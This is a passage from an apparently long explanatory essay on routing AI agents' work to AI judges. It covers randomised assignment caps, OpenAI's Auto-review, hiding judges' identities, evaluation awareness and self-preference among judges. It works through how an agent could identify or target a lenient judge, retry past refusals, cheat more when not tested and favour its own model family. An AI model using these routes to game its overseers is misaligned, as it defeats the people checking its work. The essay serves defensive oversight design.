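The second step turns the probabilities into an actual assignment. Drawing each pairing separately could give one paper too many reviewers and another too few. Instead, the algorithm finds a loop of undecided pairings and shifts probability around it, raising every other pairing and lowering the rest until at least one reaches 0 or 1. It chooses at random which set to raise, with odds that keep each pairing's overall probability unchanged. It repeats this until every pairing is decided.

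For example, suppose a security specialist and a database specialist must each review one of two code changes. A good match scores 1, a poor one scores 0.5, and no pairing may have a probability above 70%. The first step gives each good match a probability of 70% and each poor match 30%. These four pairings form a loop, and shifting probability around it produces either two good matches or two poor ones, depending on the direction. The algorithm chooses the good matches 70% of the time, for an average total score of 1.7. The total would be 2 without the cap, so the cap lowers match quality by 15%.

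On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a model of how strangers come to collude over bids, puts the usual loss at 5% to 15%. Review quality may fall by less, since similarity scores only roughly predict who will write a good review. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports that randomisation reduced review quality only marginally. The same study used the random assignments to estimate how well other ways of matching reviewers would have worked. A company could similarly use its log of draws to test a new router.

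A cap on each judge's chance of being assigned would limit an AI's influence over a router that considers expertise. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* cites earlier work in which authors raised their chance of getting a particular reviewer by adding sentences similar to that reviewer's publications. An agent could similarly write its changes to suit the lenient judge in the five-judge example. Without a cap, it could get that judge every time, and 90% of its flawed work would pass. A 50% cap would reduce this to 47.5%, and a 25% cap to about 26%, close to the 22% of an even draw. The right cap depends on how much the judges differ in expertise and in leniency.

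The caps can also vary, so a company could set the cap at zero for an AI judge built from the same model as the agent. Jecmen and colleagues show how to keep two reviewers from the same institution off the same paper, with little further loss of match quality. A company could likewise never draw two AI judges from the same model family, since their errors coincide more often.

Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) report in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* that the AAAI artificial intelligence conference has used the method several times and that the review platform OpenReview offers it. They also point out that if three reviewers suit a paper equally well and the cap is 50%, the algorithm may split the paper between two of them and leave out the third, even though including the third would not make the match any worse. Their version gives less credit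 for each further increase in a pairing's probability, so it spreads assignments more evenly.

Manipulation hasn't gone away. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI reported signs of coordinated bidding during the review cycle for its 2027 conference, and responded by barring pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers and auditing other suspicious cases. In the paper's simulation, coordinated bids more than doubled how often colluding AI reviewers got the papers they wanted. The simulation assigned papers without random caps, so it shows what the caps need to prevent but not whether they work.

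### Auto-review: one assigned reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026 for its coding agent Codex, prevents the agent from choosing its overseer but doesn't assign one at random. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. When it requests permission to do something outside the sandbox, the system sends the request to a separate reviewing agent.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

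As with Claude Code's users, the approval rate of about 99% is a poor measure of leniency. Tests with invented dangerous actions are a better one. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, such as by weakening security settings, so its leniency was 9.7%. It refused 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in what the agent had read.

Auto-review also limits resubmission. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex receives an instruction after a refusal not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Auto-review interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. If each attempt at an overeager action had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, at least one of three attempts would succeed 26% of the time. But any approval resets the count of consecutive refusals. An agent that made a harmless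 request after every second refusal could make ten attempts before being interrupted, and at least one would succeed 64% of the time. The real odds should be lower because the reviewer sees a transcript of the session and would probably notice the repeated attempts.

With a single reviewer, the agent can't seek out a more lenient one, but that reviewer's blind spots affect every approval. Choosing reviewers at random instead could make things worse. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks, so a pool that included weaker models would let more dangerous actions through. A company could instead keep its strongest reviewer for every request and send a random sample of the approvals to an AI judge from another model family, with experts settling disagreements. The agent still couldn't choose its reviewer, and the company could find some of the mistakes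 among the 713 approvals.

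## Can an AI be kept from knowing who judges it?

Random assignment stops an AI from choosing its judge, but the AI may still find out which judge it got. Blind routing can hide the judge's identity from the AI, so that the AI can't tailor its work to that judge's tastes. It can also hide the AI's identity from the judge to prevent favouritism. *Chatbot Arena*, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, hides the models' identities from the voters and the voters' identities from the models.

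Removing names is easy but often isn't enough. Models can frequently tell a test from real use, and many AI judges favour writing from their own model family even when it isn't labelled.

### Why a randomly drawn judge should stay hidden

In the earlier example, four AI judges each passed 5% of flawed work and the fifth passed 90%. Assigning judges at random made careful work worthwhile, even though the extra effort was equivalent to 0.6 of the reward. That depends on the AI not knowing which judge it will get. If it learns the judge's name before it starts, care adds 0.95 to its expected reward with a strict judge but only 0.10 with the lenient one. It will then be careless on the one in five tasks that go to the lenient judge, and 18% of all its work will be both flawed and approved.

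Hiding the judge can help even if all the judges are equally strict. Suppose each passes 5% of flawed work, but 60% if the work has a feature that this judge overrates, such as long comments. Each judge overrates a different feature, and a piece of work can have only one of them. An AI that knows its judge gets 60% of its flawed work through, while one that doesn't gets only 16%. In the notation used earlier, where f_i(y) is the chance that judge i passes work y, the best average pass rates are

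judge announced: (1/n) Σ max_y f_i(y)

judge hidden: max_y (1/n) Σ f_i(y).

The highest average score an AI can get when it knows its judge is never lower than the highest it can get when it doesn't. The two are equal if one piece of work can please every judge as much as possible, so hiding the judge's identity doesn't help against a weakness that the whole pool shares.

Trial courts accept this problem. A plaintiff writes the complaint before the court draws a judge, but both sides soon learn the judge's name and can adapt everything they file afterwards. Ganglmair and colleagues suspected, on thin evidence, that defendants in Waco adapted to Judge Albright in this way. Learning the name early also gave the Alabama lawyers time to drop their cases.

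Appeals courts can wait longer to name judges, because they receive most of the written arguments before a hearing. The Federal Circuit normally names its three judges on the morning of the hearing, so lawyers write without knowing who will decide. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, usually names them weeks ahead. Early notice lets lawyers concentrate on what those judges care about, which can improve the hearing but also slant it. A party that expects to lose also has more time to settle.

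If an AI has to finish its work before its judges are drawn, keeping their identities secret matters mainly when the AI revises the work after a refusal, or when it meets the same judges over many tasks.

### How a judge's identity leaks

An AI can identify its reviewer from the feedback's vocabulary, its length or the faults it mentions. Grading instructions can also reveal the reviewer if they end up in material the AI can read. Response time is another clue, since a small model usually answers faster than a large one and a person takes longer than either. Over many rounds, even verdicts without comments can reveal a reviewer's habits, such as always rejecting a certain style of code.

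A policy in training can adapt to a judge without working out the judge's name. If a cue in the request tends to accompany a particular judge, training will reinforce whatever that judge approves when the cue appears. The models that learned to target easily pleased users relied on such cues. Even an unreliable cue can help. In the example with five overrated features, an AI that guesses its judge correctly half the time gets 32.5% of its flawed work through, twice as much as with random guessing.

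There is good evidence that models write in recognisable styles. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) had six models read transcripts of real conversations and judge whether each came from a test. All six rated the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had written a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The differences remained after the reading models rewrote up to nine of the last messages in each conversation. The study concerned assistants, not reviewers, but an AI judge that writes comments probably leaves similar traces.

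A company can reduce these leaks by using one format for all feedback, releasing verdicts after a fixed delay and hiding grading instructions from the AI. The company could also have one model rewrite every comment. This would disguise each reviewer's style but not the substance, so a reviewer who always asks about database queries would still be easy to recognise.

### Do models notice tests?

An AI that can't identify its judge may still notice that it is being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results don't show whether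 models think about being tested while they work.

Other evidence suggests they often do. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests and its reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized", meaning that the model's written reasoning doesn't always mention them. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task itself, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible as training proceeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model writes this reasoning down.

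Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness in its automated audits. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores how far awareness of being in a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge scored awareness as affecting a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic discloses little about how those choices changed. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks the consequences aren't real.

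A small experiment points to the first possibility for one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. If the pattern is general, a company whose tests are recognisable as tests would see about a fifth of the cheating that occurs elsewhere.

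Research on other models is mixed on whether thinking they are being tested changes their behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added such thoughts to a model's reasoning or removed them. This changed how often models acted covertly in an experiment by Schoen and colleagues, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models in one by Knecht and colleagues. Uncertainty about the effect can itself make a test less useful. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

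### Do AI judges favour their own kind?

Hiding an AI's identity from its judge is meant to prevent favouritism. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that eight widely used models linked positive words with their own names and companies. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured that identity instead. But this evidence came mostly from word association, and labels seem to have less effect on how newer models grade. When Anthropic told its models that Claude had written a transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of the company's findings. The older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism.

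Even when answers are unlabelled, a judge may favour writing that resembles its own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models, where a family is a set of related models from one developer. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 requests, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, so any answer from its family came from another model in that family.

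The obvious test is whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. By that measure, Qwen looked biased by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, but mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same family. If P(j, c) is the average support that judge j gives to family c, the favouritism of family f is

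P(f, f) − (1/3) Σ_{j≠f} P(j, f).

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four judges favoured related models, by about 3 to 8 points. Adjusting for human verdicts on the same answers didn't shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, since the judges could predict related models' text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. Answer order was a larger problem, and blinding doesn't solve it. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

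### Is the preference deserved?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on maths, factual questions and code, where they knew the correct answers, using pairs in which one model's answer was right and the other's was wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But in the pairs where its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because such pairs were rare.

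Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much less often the judge chose the replacement. In one test of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers a 39% chance of winning on average, but only 7 percentage points of that were specific to its own writing. For Gemma-2-9B, the average was 44%, with 23 points specific to its own writing.

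Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and found that the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 90% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Models therefore do favour their own work, but much less than the early studies suggested.

If a judge passes faulty code from a model in its own family because both models lack the knowledge to spot the fault, hiding which model wrote the code won't help. A judge from another family might help, because it is less likely to lack the same knowledge.

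Current models also differ in whom they favour. Five AI judges in Han and Kim's study compared chatbot answers without seeing which systems wrote them. For each provider, the researchers measured how much higher each judge scored that provider's systems than human voters did. The table shows each judge's figure for its own provider minus its average for the others.

| AI judge | Extra support for its own provider |
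|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +19 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +13 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | −4 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −14 points |

Three of the five judges favoured their own provider, while Haiku marked its relatives down. These results are measured against people's votes, though, and the voters may have been wrong. They ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth, and the data don't show which ranking is right. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, and the same caution applies to that figure.

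Connections other than family can also produce favouritism. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that AI judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. A company that buys both its agent and its AI judge may not know of such a link.

### Disguising the author

Since style reveals the author, a company could alter it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had another model replace two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. Restyling code without changing what it did had a similar effect.

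A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers had the same style, strengthened the judge's preference for its own wrong answers. With no difference in style to go on, it apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Disguise can hide an author's habits, but the author's opinions remain visible, and a judge that shares them will still tend to approve.

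Disguising the work by rewriting it is also a poor fit for code review, because the reviewer should examine the exact code that will run, and a rewritten version may hide a fault or add one. Drawing AI judges from other model families is a simpler protection for most companies. The router then needs a record of which model wrote the work, but the judge doesn't.

### When is blindness worth its costs?

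A hidden judge has to reveal less, which makes its feedback less useful. An agent told only "refused", without the reasons that Claude Code's AI judge gives, would have to guess what was wrong and might use up its attempts. It also couldn't ask the judge directly what a comment meant. The company could pass questions through a neutral channel, but each answer would give the agent another clue to the judge's identity.

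Hiding the reviewer also weakens accountability. In the 1990s, Peru tried people accused of terrorism before "faceless" judges, whose identities were hidden to protect them from reprisals. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the practice in 1999, partly because defendants couldn't assess the impartiality of judges they couldn't identify. An AI agent has no right to know who reviews it, but the people affected by its work need someone to answer for an approval. A company should therefore hide the reviewer only from the AI and keep for itself the kind of full record that Bashi AI lacked.

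Hiding the AI's identity from a human reviewer creates a different problem, because a reviewer who knows that a particular agent tends to weaken its tests can look for that fault first.

These drawbacks are small in training, because the model usually receives only a score, without an explanation, and has no need to ask questions. Hiding the judge also helps most in training, where a huge number of verdicts can reinforce any habit that pleases a judge the model can recognise. Developers should keep judge names, grading instructions and other cues out of training requests wherever they can.

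For routine work after deployment, hiding the reviewer's identity until the AI has submitted its work is probably enough. The reviewer can then explain a refusal and answer questions. A limit on attempts restricts how much the AI gains from learning that reviewer's tastes. For decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as approving a new system for release, the company could add a final check by a second reviewer whom the AI never hears from.

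Models are getting better at spotting tests, so a company can instead recheck a random sample of the AI's ordinary work, chosen only after the work is finished. While the AI is working, nothing distinguishes the work that will be rechecked, so it has no cue to detect. It may still gamble on not being rechecked. If the company rechecks 5% of approvals and an agent gets ten faulty changes approved, the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.
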